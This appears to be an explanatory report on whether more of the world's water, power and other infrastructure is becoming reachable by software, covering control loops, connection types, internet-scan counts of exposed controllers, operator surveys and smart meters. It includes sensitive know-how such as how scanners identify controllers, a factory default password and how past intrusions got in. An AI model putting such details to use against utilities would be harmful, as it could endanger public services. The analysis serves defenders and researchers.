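# Will more or less of the world's infrastructure be reachable by software?

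## What it means for infrastructure to be reachable by software

Water, electricity, fuel, hospital care and payments all depend on equipment that computers monitor and increasingly control. Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) that handles email and invoices. The US standards agency NIST's 2023 guide to securing OT covers industrial controls, building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks. Early OT ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary protocols and had little contact with other computer networks. Operators have since linked much of it to their business systems and fitted it for remote access. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies,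 reports that systems that once stood alone, or that people worked by hand, are still becoming interconnected and remotely operated.

It is hard to predict whether the trend will last another decade, partly because "connected" covers very different situations. The word can describe a pump that accepts commands from anyone on the internet, or one that accepts them only from a single named engineer, for one hour, after two identity checks.

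### Inside a pumping station

The water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, supplies a little over 6,600 customers. WaterWorld's *Aliquippa, Pennsylvania suffers cyberattack on booster station PLC* describes one of the authority's sites, a small booster station that maintains water pressure for two nearby townships. Outsiders know about the station because attackers disabled its controller in November 2023. Its general design is similar to that of thousands of others.

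A station like this runs on a loop. A sensor measures the pressure in the pipe and sends the reading to a controller, a small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). The controller compares the reading with a set point, the pressure the engineers want. If the pressure is too low, the controller sends a command to an actuator, in this case the switch or drive of a pump motor. The pump raises the pressure, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. NIST puts the cycle time of such loops at milliseconds to minutes. Controllers in waterworks also fill tanks, match chemical doses to the flow, collect data for the monthly compliance report and raise alarms, according to CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023).

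People watch the readings and change the set points on an operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI). The controller at Aliquippa came with its own screen. Most utilities also have a control room some distance away, where a server polls each station in turn, perhaps every five seconds or every minute, stores the readings and sends out new set points. The industry calls this whole arrangement SCADA, for supervisory control and data acquisition. Because the control room supervises and the local controller runs the equipment, a station can often keep pumping for a while on its last instructions if the link drops.

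The link between a remote site and the main control system may be radio, telephone line, fibre or satellite. Water utilities often use cellular modems to connect their tanks, wells and sewage lift stations. The US Environmental Protection Agency's factsheet *Limit OT Connections to Public Internet* (2024) gives these modems as its example of an internet connection that utilities easily overlook. Unless a modem is on the phone company's private network, it may unintentionally put the site on the public internet.

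A path to the pump can also be indirect. *Threat-Based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (Srinivasan and Karimi, 2025) describes the usual layered model, called the Purdue model. From bottom to top, its layers are: sensors and valves, controllers, operator screens, site-wide systems, a buffer zone, and the business networks with their email and web servers. Srinivasan and Karimi find that most attacks on OT came in through the IT side. Someone who can get from the office network to the control room, and from there to the station, can reach a controller that has no internet connection of its own.

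### Five states of connection

Suppose the same booster station existed in five versions.

A directly exposed controller responds to anyone on the public internet who finds its address. Finding it takes little skill because search engines such as Shodan index internet-connected devices, including industrial ones. Aliquippa's controller was probably exposed this way. CISA judged that the attackers likely got in through weak password security and internet exposure. It urged owners of the same make of controller to check that they were no longer using the factory password, "1111".

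With mediated access, an engineer can still work the pump from home, but only through a system that checks who she is. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies, describes one such design. The engineer connects to a machine in a buffer zone, which relays her session to the controller and monitors it. Connections start from inside the OT network, so no port on the controller's side is open to the internet. Some operators switch the link on only during a job. Private cellular networks and equipment makers' cloud services also count as mediated access if they check who the user is.

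In a third version, the infrastructure is connected but can operate without the connection. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026), distinguishes physical separation from isolation. Physical separation means that the OT network shares no active equipment, such as switches or routers, with other networks. Isolation means the ability to disconnect and keep operating. In the centre's example, an imaginary electricity transmission company disconnects in steps. It first cuts off remote workers, then staff who connect from other networks on the premises, then every link between OT and non-OT systems, then the less important links to other OT networks, and finally everything else. In earlier guidance, the centre said a critical service should be able to operate in isolation for three months (ASD's ACSC, 2025). A station that can isolate itself still counts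 as reachable, because its links are normally up and outsiders with permission can use them.

The air-gapped version is never connected to an outside network. The loop and the screen still work, but anyone who wants to change the set point has to drive there, so the station is not reachable. Malware can still get in. Srinivasan and Karimi recount that Stuxnet, which ruined up to a tenth of the 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, entered by USB stick. Some stations are also recorded as air-gapped when they are not. NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside an OT network may be missing from the network diagram. Such errors mostly make the recorded number of reachable stations too low, because a station with a forgotten modem is counted as unreachable.

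An operator starts a purely manual pump with a hand switch and reads the pressure off a dial, so the pump has nothing software can connect to.

So the exposed station, the mediated station and the station that can isolate on demand all count as reachable, and the air-gapped and manual ones do not. A station behind a data diode is a borderline case. The diode is a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction, so a utility can use one to let people elsewhere read the station but not command it. Such a station counts as reachable here because reading is a form of access, but it carries much less risk. In 2013 an intruder got into the control system of a dam in New York State through a cellular modem, but only managed to read the status of the sluice gate, which was offline for maintenance.

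### Path, permission and survival

People arguing about connected infrastructure tend to conflate whether a path to the equipment exists, who may use that path, and whether the service can keep running without it.

Almost anyone could reach the controller at Aliquippa remotely. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is our water safe?*, an alarm alerted the crew, who quickly switched to manual operation, and customers noticed nothing. The article adds that not every water authority has a built-in manual backup. A utility without one could have lost water pressure with the same controller, modem and password.

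In July 2026, attackers targeted internet-facing controllers at water utilities in at least seven US states. They locked operators out by changing the devices' network addresses and setting new passwords. The damage varied considerably, which FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) attributes to whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, its model, the function it supported, and whether staff could take over by hand. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

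Each of the main remedies changes something different. Zero trust is a security design that grants no trust based on network location and repeatedly checks identity, context and risk. It changes who may use the path: the engineer has to prove more about herself, but she can then command the pump as before. Manual operation changes whether the service survives. NIST recommends that systems be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more of the work, and then to no automation at all. A crew can practise this every month and still leave the modem on, so the system stays reachable. Isolation on demand closes the path for the length of the emergency, and only an air gap removes it permanently.

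Official guidance blurs the difference between taking a controller off the public internet and making it unreachable by software. FBI and EPA tell utilities to disconnect their controllers from the public-facing internet, but the method they recommend is a secure gateway that brokers the connection. EPA also asks utilities to eliminate connections between operational technology and the internet, except those with a documented operational need. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* separates the measures more clearly, listing removal from the public internet, secure remote access and practice in manual operation as different items. A utility could follow all of this advice and have no exposed controllers and a crew well practised in manual operation, yet still have as many stations reachable by software as before.

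Even when an operator can cut a link, the service may not keep running afterwards. Srinivasan and Karimi note that when ransomware hits a company's office systems, companies now commonly disconnect OT from IT to stop the spread, and production then suffers because the plant relied on office computers for shipping, inventory and customer records. Their list of incidents includes the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplied about half the fuel of the US East Coast. The attack reached the company's IT network, and the pipeline shut down for a week. Dependencies can also be obscure, such as the shared login directories, backup services and clock synchronisation signals that ASD's ACSC mentions.

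### The reachable share as a fraction

The reachable share of a sector is the part of it that some outside path leads to, divided by the whole:

reachable share = sum of (*w* × *r*) ÷ sum of *w*

Both sums run over every unit in the sector. *r* is 1 if a unit is reachable and 0 if it is not, and *w* is its weight. The result is a share of sites if every station has a weight of 1, or a share of people if each station is weighted by the number of people it serves. Weighting by devices or capacity works the same way.

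In a hypothetical region with 1,000 pumping stations, 300 have a connection at the start, and 60 of those are directly exposed. Ten years later, 700 have a connection and 30 are directly exposed. The reachable share has risen from 30% to 70%, while the directly exposed share has halved from 6% to 3%. Someone who scanned the region's internet addresses would find only the exposed stations and might well report that the region was disconnecting its stations. The scan would miss the stations behind gateways and private networks, which increased from 240 to 670.

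Changing the weights can reverse the result again. Suppose 100 of the stations are large and serve 9,000 people each, and the other 900 are small and serve 1,000 each. At the start, all the large stations and 200 small ones are connected. During the decade, the operators air-gap every large station and connect 500 more small ones. Suppose also that each station began with ten devices, and that the 300 stations that end the decade unconnected have each gained 50 sensors wired only to the local controller.

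| Invented region of 1,000 stations | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Stations directly exposed | 6% | 3% |
| Stations reachable | 30% | 70% |
| People served by reachable stations | 61% | 39% |
| Devices at reachable stations | 30% | 28% |

Every row describes the same region, but connectivity is rising quickly by number of stations, falling by number of people, and hardly changing by number of devices.

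None of these denominators is right for every purpose. A count of devices suits someone who sells software to run them. People served or capacity is a better guide to the harm an attack could do, and ASD's ACSC uses capacity when it tells operators to set emergency targets in megawatts or gallons of water a day. Published figures often use whatever unit was available. After an attack on the satellite company Viasat in 2022, the turbine maker Enercon lost remote control of 5,800 wind turbines with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. That loss can be measured by the number of turbines or by their capacity, which equals that of several large power stations. Remote control of all of them depended on one company's satellite service.

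The share of infrastructure reachable by software is a poor measure for payment systems. A pump can run without a network, but moving money between banks requires one, so the share for payment systems is already close to 100% and can rise little. ASD's ACSC acknowledges that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations whose core work depends on internet-facing services or whose sites are widely scattered.

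Several forces increase the share of infrastructure that software can reach. Remote links are cheap, and NCSC lists real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote administration among the benefits that lead operators to connect. Robots add machines that need a network. Developers also now build special interfaces, such as those that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using software tools. The opposing forces are isolation rules, requirements to keep manual operation possible, stricter access control, laws that keep internal networks separate from the internet, and public distrust of AI agents.

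## Internet scans: how many control systems are directly exposed

Direct exposure is the only kind of connection that outsiders can count without asking the operator. Several companies and researchers probe the public internet for industrial equipment, and a few have done so long enough to show a trend. Their recent worldwide counts range from about 68,000 to about 180,000 devices. Most of that difference comes from their methods, which are easier to understand by following a single probe.

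### How a scanner recognises a controller

Suppose a pumping station's controller sits behind a cellular modem with a public internet address. The scanning company Censys would find it in two stages, which Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys*. First, the company's machines send short requests to open a connection. Each goes to one address and one port, a numbered channel on which a device listens for a particular kind of traffic. Censys tries about 200 common or important ports on every ordinary (IPv4) address each day, and takes about nine months to try all 65,000 or so ports.

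A reply at this stage shows only that something is listening. In the second stage, the scanner works out which protocol the device uses. It waits to see if the device sends data first, then tries the protocol usually used on that port, then other common ones. For example, a Rockwell controller usually uses a protocol called EtherNet/IP on port 44818, and it will give its maker, model and serial number to anyone who asks, without a password. Censys labels a device as a control system only if the scanner and the device complete the protocol's opening exchange, or handshake. It repeats the check at least daily and deletes a service that hasn't responded for 72 hours.

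Looser tests produce large errors. Shodan identified controllers running the CODESYS software by looking for the words "operating" and "system" in replies on one port, a test that hundreds of thousands of ordinary web services also passed. In August 2024 Shodan listed 216,000 CODESYS devices, of which Durumeric and colleagues could confirm 2,600. It also listed 299,000 fuel-tank gauges, of which they confirmed 2,900. The team works for Censys, so its ranking of rival engines calls for some caution, but bias is unlikely to explain a hundredfold error. Censys's own list also had errors. The team confirmed about 16,000 of its 30,000 entries for one protocol, WDBRPC.

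Some operator screens can be recognized by their appearance. Shodan stores screenshots of services that display a screen, and Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) showed in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* that automated image analysis can pick out the industrial ones.

### Counting one make of controller

After attackers disabled Rockwell Automation controllers at US water utilities in July 2026, several companies counted the manufacturer's exposed devices. Censys found 2,945 in the United States on 30 July, down from 3,891 in April. The security company Flare found 1,610, or 1,512 after removing decoys. Forescout (2026), another security company, found 2,844 on 3 August.

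WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) gave utilities a still wider US range, from 1,512 to 4,148, but the upper figure is Censys's worldwide count.

Flare attributes the differences partly to Shodan, the search engine it used, which does not put a product label on every device that Censys recognises (Cheek, 2026, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*). Most of this gap seems to come from the wording of the search, because Forescout also used Shodan but searched for the vendor's name in the replies, and its total came within 4% of Censys's.

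Cheek's other corrections concern what a "host", a device answering at one internet address, represents. Of 4,131 hosts worldwide that returned a Rockwell identity, 1,503 were running management software for one of two brands of cellular modem. In these cases the modem holds the public address and forwards traffic to a controller behind it, so the count is not necessarily too high. But a utility that secures only the controller leaves the modem open.

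One site can also occupy many addresses. Cheek grouped 434 US hosts by neighbouring address and got 285 probable installations. One run of 19 addresses in Georgia, all with the same web server and open ports, looked like a single deployment. At that ratio, Censys's 2,945 US hosts would be about 1,900 installations. The sample was not random, and search results tend to list neighbouring addresses together, so the actual number of installations could be higher.

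Decoys also inflate the totals. Security researchers set up honeypots, computers that imitate controllers to attract and study attackers. Flare found 42 supposed Rockwell controllers with the same serial number, all on rented cloud servers, and a second group of 15. Censys labels the decoys it recognises but leaves them in its published Rockwell total. Rodda and Mavroudis treat counts based on such labels as a lower bound, because the software appears to detect only known designs.

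Researchers disagree about how often control systems change addresses. Durumeric and colleagues warn that systems on mobile networks often receive new ones, which would make a scanner count the same device twice. Cheek tracked 2,623 Rockwell devices by model and serial number and found that only 28 had changed address. The devices did, however, stop and start responding. A collection at one point in time found 1,512 controllers, while one spread over a month found 2,810, a difference Cheek attributes to links that drop out and return. A utility that checks its own addresses once and finds nothing may have checked while the link was down.

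Scans of the modern Rockwell protocol also miss the company's oldest controllers, which use an earlier protocol. Flare searched for these controllers separately and found 41 in the United States, 34 of which were absent from the other data.

Cheek estimates, with moderate confidence, that between 1,600 and 2,100 separate US installations are reachable at any given moment. Even a perfect total would be little help to a single utility. WaterISAC advises its members to check their own internet addresses more than once and to ask their contractors what they installed.

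### World totals since 2021

Kopriva (2024) compared counts of internet-accessible industrial devices from May 2021 and April 2024 in *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*, written for the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security-monitoring project. The Shodan and Censys counts each rose by roughly 30,000. Most of the increase was in devices using Modbus, an old and very common protocol with no built-in security. Shodan's count rose soon after May 2021 and then stayed near 100,000. A jump followed by a plateau could reflect better detection as easily as new connections, so these figures are weak evidence of steady growth.

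Kopriva's comparison also shows how much the count depends on the definition. In April 2024 Censys gave 237,200 devices its broad industrial label, but only 106,200 of them used one of the main industrial protocols. The scanning organisation Shadowserver counted only 61,700, mainly because it detected about 6,300 Modbus devices where Censys detected 54,770.

Censys counted about 129,000 exposed control-system hosts in 2024 and about 134,000 in early 2026 (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). It had first announced 138,000 for 2026, which Underhill (2026) reported in July in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. In a note dated 27 August, Censys (2026) said it had removed some of those hosts because they were probably not real control systems. Removing them cut the growth rate from 7% to 4%.

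Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, and one host can run several, so its figure of 145,000 for 2024 isn't comparable with either total. This difference in unit is the most likely reason for the gap. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported the 145,000 services as "systems", so anyone comparing that headline with the 2026 figure would see an 8% fall, although Censys measured a 4% rise.

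The security company Bitsight counts the unique addresses it sees each month. Its count rose by 12% during 2024, from roughly 160,000 to 180,000. In September 2025, Umbelino warned in *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* that it might reach 200,000 "in less than a year". But *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports that the count had peaked in January 2025 and stayed around 170,000 for the rest of that year. It would have had to grow by 18% in nine months to reach 200,000 by September 2026, and Umbelino now writes that the trend towards that figure has disappeared.

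Bitsight's 2026 report also gives a total of about 180,000 for 2025, which looks unchanged from the year before, but it covers 15 protocols, up from 13 in the earlier series.

| Series | Unit | Earlier count | Later count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kopriva, from Shodan | Industrial devices | 80,800 (May 2021) | 111,100 (April 2024) | +38% |
| Kopriva, from Censys | Industrial devices | 74,200 (May 2021) | 106,200 (April 2024) | +43% |
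| Censys | Distinct hosts | 129,000 (2024) | 134,000 (early 2026) | +4% |
| Umbelino, for Bitsight | Unique addresses a month, 13 protocols | 180,000 (late 2024) | 170,000 (most of 2025) | −6% |

Rodda and Mavroudis found far fewer devices, 68,243, although they too searched for 15 protocols. They did not search for Niagara Fox, a building-management protocol that together with Modbus makes up about half of Bitsight's total. Bitsight also accumulates its counts over a month, so they probably include many devices that are online only part of the time.

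On this evidence, direct exposure has been roughly level since 2024, and possibly since late 2021. The two recent series moved in opposite directions, and both changes are small compared with the known errors. Censys's August correction removed about 4,000 hosts, nearly as many as the 5,000 its series gained. Level exposure is still disappointing after years of official warnings. *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* (Geller, 2026) reports that neither published vulnerabilities nor hacking campaigns have reduced the total much. For comparison, Censys measured a 63% rise in exposed AI software in nine months.

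### Newer protocols on the same equipment

The number of devices exposed on traditional industrial protocols can hold steady while exposure grows on others. Modern controllers often include a web server, a remote-login service or MQTT, a messaging protocol that can send readings straight to a cloud platform. Umbelino tracked industrial devices on these other protocols through 2025 and found the numbers slowly rising. He treats the increase as a normal result of manufacturers adding features. A utility that replaces a 20-year-old controller may get several new network services it didn't request.

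These services also make an attack easier. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the exposed control-system hosts in Censys's data also run an ordinary IT service. An intruder who knows how to break into a web server may not need to understand the industrial protocol.

Bitsight's 13-protocol series would not count a device that answered only on the newer protocols, so some of the 6% fall could be equipment that changed protocol but stayed online. Umbelino does not estimate how much.

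### Do owners disconnect equipment that attackers target?

If attacks frighten owners into disconnecting their systems, exposure should fall fastest among the products that attackers have targeted. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) tested a similar idea by counting exposed devices from four product lines that Iranian hackers had attacked or shown interest in.

| Product | June 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
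|---|---|---|---|
| Unitronics controllers and screens | 1,697 | 1,649 | −2.8% |
| Orpak fuel-station software | 123 | 85 | −30.9% |
| Red Lion controllers and screens | 2,639 | 2,303 | −12.7% |
| Tridium Niagara building systems | 43,167 | 40,200 | −6.9% |

All four fell, but the relative sizes of the declines don't fit the explanation. Unitronics, the make disabled at Aliquippa in 2023, fell least. Niagara fell by more than twice as much, and Censys knew of no Iranian attack on it. Orpak's large percentage represents 38 installations. Exposure of Unitronics, Red Lion and Niagara products had also risen in the first half of 2025, so their declines partly reversed a recent increase. Niagara's count passed 62,000 in September 2025, then dropped back to around 40,000, and Censys could not explain why. That temporary swing of about 19,000 is almost four times the growth in Censys's world total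 between 2024 and 2026.

The national figures give the idea more support. The number of exposed Unitronics devices fell by 39% in the United States, where the Aliquippa attack had made the brand notorious. In Israel the number fell from May 2025, as concern about Iranian hackers grew, then rose steadily from late September. By March 2026 it was 12% higher than in June 2025, so if fear caused the drop, the effect wore off within months.

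Forescout reports that Shodan listed 7,814 exposed Rockwell controllers worldwide in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a fall of 47%. In 2018, 2024 and 2026, Rockwell warned customers against exposing them. Censys's US count also dropped by a quarter between April and July 2026, after a federal alert about Iranian-linked attacks on exposed controllers. Cheek cautions that two snapshots are not enough to tell repairs from links that happened to be down. But he found that the number online changes by only about 1% from day to day, so a drop that large probably includes some controllers that were really disconnected.

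It is too early to know how the summer attacks affected the number of exposed systems. Forescout's count on 3 August, a week after the attacks began, was 4,407, about 6% above June. Few utilities could have reorganised their remote access in a week, and new decoys might have added to the total. Censys (2026) released its full annual report on 14 October, but its control-system total dates from early 2026, before the attacks.

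### Finding the owners

Direct contact with owners has worked much better than general warnings. In October 2024 Censys found 268 US towns and cities whose water systems had operator screens that anyone could use without logging in. The EPA and state water administrators contacted the utilities, and Durumeric and colleagues report that the utilities took more than 97% of the screens off the internet. None of the global series shows a fall nearly as large.

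The method depends on knowing which operator to contact. About 70% of exposed control-system hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, and Censys has found that share stable for two and a half years. The public registration record for an address on a mobile network lists the phone company, which does not run the equipment and has no authority to reconfigure it. Verizon's cellular network carries 10% of the exposed hosts worldwide and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens, according to Pogorelec. A few Rockwell devices are on networks registered to a municipality, and Cheek could trace those to an operator from public records.

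Cheek infers, with moderate confidence, that outside contractors installed a substantial share of these devices and that the utilities never recorded them. A utility that does not know it has a modem cannot respond to a warning about it.

Umbelino says internet providers should notify subscribers whose industrial systems are exposed, since they can see industrial traffic on their own networks. If large carriers did this routinely, direct exposure could fall quickly, because so much of it is concentrated on a few networks. The stable 70% suggests that providers have not yet done this on any scale.

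### Regional differences and the missing denominator

The world total has stayed level while the number of exposed hosts has fallen in Europe and risen in Asia. Europe's share fell from 36.5% in 2024 to 32% in early 2026, and Asia's rose from 22% to 25%. Based on Censys's totals, Europe went from about 47,000 hosts to 43,000, and Asia from about 28,000 to 33,500. The United States has more than 40,000, about as many as all of Europe. Turkey, the country with the second most, has fewer than 10,000.

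France, Italy and Belgium account for about 85% of Europe's decline. Censys mentions the EU's newer cybersecurity rules as one possible factor. But EU-wide rules would not easily explain a decline concentrated in three countries, unless those countries enforced them much earlier or more strictly than their neighbours.

Bitsight's data confirm the claim about Belgium. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the number of exposed Modbus devices there fell by 42% and the number using KNX, a building-control protocol, fell by 50%, although the number using BACnet, another building protocol, rose by 80%. Exposure grew elsewhere in Europe. Portugal's Modbus count rose by 86%, and Lithuania's count of devices using a protocol for controlling electrical substations more than doubled. Umbelino asks readers to treat such changes as indications of direction, since improved probes or new decoys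 can also change the counts.

Maps of where exposed systems are within a country are even less reliable, because location databases place many of Verizon's devices in the few towns where the carrier's traffic joins the wider internet, while equipment such as pumps could be hundreds of miles away.

Raw national counts also don't account for how much equipment each country has. Umbelino wanted to divide by the number of control devices in each country, but such figures rarely exist, so he used industrial energy consumption instead. He gives Portugal 1,100 exposures and 86 terawatt-hours, or about 13 exposures per terawatt-hour. The United Kingdom has 2,600 exposures and, on his figures, 814 terawatt-hours, or about 3. By this measure, Portugal is four times as exposed as the United Kingdom. Lithuania has by far the highest rate, and the United States, China, Russia and Japan have the lowest.

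The ratio is a reasonable first attempt at ranking countries, but it does not measure the share of a country's control systems that is reachable. Umbelino acknowledges that a few energy-intensive plants can make a country look safer than it is. Industrial energy use is also a poor guide to how many control systems a country has in commercial buildings, where many of the exposed devices run heating and lighting.

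### Equipment that disappears from the count

Scans miss mediated access, as in the hypothetical region of 1,000 stations. Censys does not try to get past logins or reach devices on private networks behind a shared public address. Cheek notes that no external method can detect devices on a phone company's private network. Forescout advises utilities to move their cellular modems onto such private networks or behind a protected gateway. If a utility does this, the counts in this section no longer include its stations, though software can still reach them.

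Owners could have produced the 47% fall in exposed Rockwell controllers by unplugging equipment, moving it behind a gateway, or replacing it with another make, and Shodan's records look the same in all three cases. Unplugging a controller would lower the reachable share, while moving it behind a gateway would leave the share unchanged. The effect of replacing it would depend on how the owner connected the new one.

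## Surveys, installation figures and costs: connections that scans cannot see

Scans miss mediated access, so evidence about it comes from surveying operators or from counting equipment that needs a network to work. The SANS Institute, a US company that trains security staff, has run the longest series of these surveys, covering industrial organisations since 2017. Its surveys are a good source on how organisations guard remote connections, but not on how many they have.

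SANS counts survey respondents, most of them security staff, and the sample changes every year. *A SANS 2021 Survey* (Bristow, 2021) had 480 responses. The *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (SANS Institute, 2023) had more than 700, followed by about 530 in 2024, 330 in 2025 and 696 in 2026. In 2025 a fifth of respondents worked in energy and 16% in information technology. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 report gives the number of sites or devices that respondents can reach from outside, so a utility with one remote link would look the same as a utility with 5,000.

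### Did half of incidents begin with remote access?

The most quoted result is from *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), which says that half of the year's incidents began with unauthorised external access. SANS asked whether the organisation had had a security incident in its OT in the past 12 months, and 22% of respondents, at most 73 people, said yes. Half of them ticked "unauthorized access (external actor)" on a list of incident types, and 38% ticked ransomware. The answers add up to 241%, so most people ticked several.

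The answers to this question show that about 36 organisations had an outsider in their systems at some point, but not how the outsider got in. An intruder who tricked an office worker with an email and then moved across to the plant would count the same as one who logged in through a vendor's remote-support tool. A later SANS Institute article describes half of the incidents as originating in "external connectivity or remote access pathways", which is more than the answers support.

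Earlier surveys asked more directly how attackers got in. Remote access services accounted for 41% of initial attack routes in 2019 and 37% in 2021. Bristow's published percentages for 2021 are all consistent with 49 respondents, so two more people choosing remote access would have erased the decline.

*SANS 2024 State of ICS/OT Cybersecurity* (Christopher, 2024) reports that by 2024 the most common route was a compromise of the IT network, at 46%, and that no other route exceeded 24%. Remote access seems to have become less important, but the 2021 survey did not list IT compromise as an answer. An attacker who used a stolen remote login to enter the office network and then reached the plant from there might have been counted under remote access in 2021 and under IT compromise in 2024.

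The 2026 results use different categories again. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that 34% of organisations had an incident, up from 22%. The most common types, at 31% each, were ransomware and the compromise of credentials shared between IT and OT. The shared-credential incidents are evidence of connection, because they require office and plant systems to accept the same accounts. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports a 1.7-fold rise in incidents, although an increase from 22% to 34% is closer to 1.5-fold.

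### The links that operators added in 2020

During the pandemic, operators who could not send staff to site connected their plants in a hurry, and many vendors supplied remote-access tools for free. Christopher (2025), in *The SANS 2025 State of ICS Security Report*, observes that many of these improvised connections were never replaced with properly planned ones, and that industrial networks still depend on them five years later. He concludes that remote access is "here to stay".

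This is a professional's judgement, and neither his 2024 nor his 2025 report includes a count of links added or removed. It is still some of the more useful evidence because, by his account, many of the links remained after the original reason for them disappeared.

Spending figures suggest the same. Nearly half of the 2025 respondents had installed or expanded secure remote access in the previous year, and 40% planned to modernise it in the next one or two years. But SANS did not offer "removed connections" as an answer to either question. An operator that had disconnected half of its sites would probably have had to tick "other", which 3% of respondents chose.

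Most of this money goes to checking who is connecting. In 2024, 75% of respondents required multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity, for remote access. Controls on what people do once connected are much rarer. In 2025, only 13% had fully implemented session recording, 11% had controls that recognise industrial devices or protocols, and 8% required someone to approve a session as it happened.

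Operators also seem to be losing track of their connections. The share who said they had documented every connection leading out of their OT fell from 62% in 2019 to 57% in 2021 and 53% in 2024. Bristow suggests that respondents had realized how complicated their networks were and had become less willing to claim full knowledge. Growth in the number of connections would produce the same trend, and the surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations. In 2025 SANS asked a different question and found that 31% had either no formal central inventory of remote access points or no inventory at all.

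According to the SANS Institute article, such an inventory should include vendor portals, cloud maintenance dashboards, remote diagnostic tools, contractors' temporary sessions and cellular modems in the field.

### Cloud services: reading more than commanding

Equipment makers' cloud services are one form of mediated access. The increase in the SANS figures on cloud use, from 40% of respondents in 2021 to 83% in 2025, does not show that cloud use surged.

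In 2021, 40% of respondents to the SANS survey used some cloud service for OT. In its 2024 report, SANS gave 39% in the main text, which it called a surge, and 26% in the summary. The 26% may come from another question, since it matches the share of respondents using "industrial cloud security" products. The questions behind the 40% and 39% figures roughly match, and they show that cloud use in OT hardly changed between 2021 and 2024. In 2025, 17% said they used no cloud services in either OT or IT. SANS counted everyone else as a cloud user, including companies whose only cloud service was office email and the 4% who did not know.

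What cloud users do with the service did change, and here SANS helpfully separated reading from commanding.

| Use of cloud services, among those using them for OT | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote monitoring only | 40% | 56% |
| Remote control of operations, with the operator screen in the cloud | 22% | 32% |
| Remote control of field devices | 26% | 28% |
| Controllers running as software in the cloud | 18% | 16% |

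The 2024 percentages are all consistent with a sample of 95 people. Even in a sample that small, the rise in monitoring is larger than chance would normally produce, but the rise in cloud-based operator screens could be due to chance. If 39% of all respondents used the cloud, about 22% used it to monitor equipment and 11% to control field devices. Energy companies were well below the average, with 18% using the cloud. Christopher attributes this to mandatory North American grid standards that do not easily accommodate cloud use.

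One-way data diodes are another sign that operators often want only to read data from their control systems. In 2024 about 40% of respondents had a diode somewhere between those systems and a riskier network.

### How far to trust operators' answers

In 2023 about 80% of facilities were confident that they had separated their control networks from IT and the internet, but only 25% collected and compared the remote-access logs that could confirm it. A year later, 22% of respondents said that at least one OT device was on the office network or connected to both the office and control networks. About a third of that group had also connected a safety system, which shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous, in one of these ways.

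Measurements support the pessimists. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Forescout analysis which found that OT and medical devices often share a network segment with ordinary office equipment. A shared segment is not necessarily open to outsiders, so the 13% does not contradict the 80% outright. But an intruder on the office network may be able to reach those devices easily.

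Some survey results are hard to believe. CPO Magazine reported that 41.5% of SANS respondents in 2021 had control systems connected directly to the public internet, compared with 11.5% in 2019. None of the internet scans shows close to a fourfold rise in any period. A change in the survey's wording or respondents seems a more likely explanation.

Managers may not know enough to answer surveys well. *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk* (gHale, 2026) describes a Honeywell survey of more than 600 industrial security leaders, in which 88% called their security programme mature but only 21% had a complete inventory of their OT equipment. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another survey, in which 68% of critical infrastructure leaders could not see every connected asset.

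The companies that sponsor these surveys usually sell products to address the problems the surveys measure. Fortinet sponsored the SANS survey in 2024, Acronis in 2025 and Claroty in 2026. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) presents the latest results. Sponsorship need not distort the answers, but people who already worry about OT security are more likely to respond. The choice of sample can matter more than any annual trend. Claroty's *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators Say a Cyberattack Has* (2026) reports that 58% of the 2,000 business and technology leaders in the company's own survey had been hit by an attack affecting operations, compared with 34% for a similar question in that year's SANS survey.

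### Equipment that needs a network to do its job

Installation figures don't depend on self-assessment, at least for equipment that operators buy in order to connect it. Smart electricity meters are by far the largest group. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 119 million in 2022, or 72% of all US electricity meters. That is nearly 900 times the number of exposed control-system hosts that Censys found worldwide. Almost none of the meters appear in scans, because they usually report over the utility's own radio network.

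Software can read every one of these meters. Many also contain a switch that lets the utility disconnect a customer remotely. Unfortunately, the US count does not separate these from meters that can only report consumption, which pose a privacy risk, whereas a few million meters with switches could be used to cut off a city. In Great Britain, the technical specification requires the switch.

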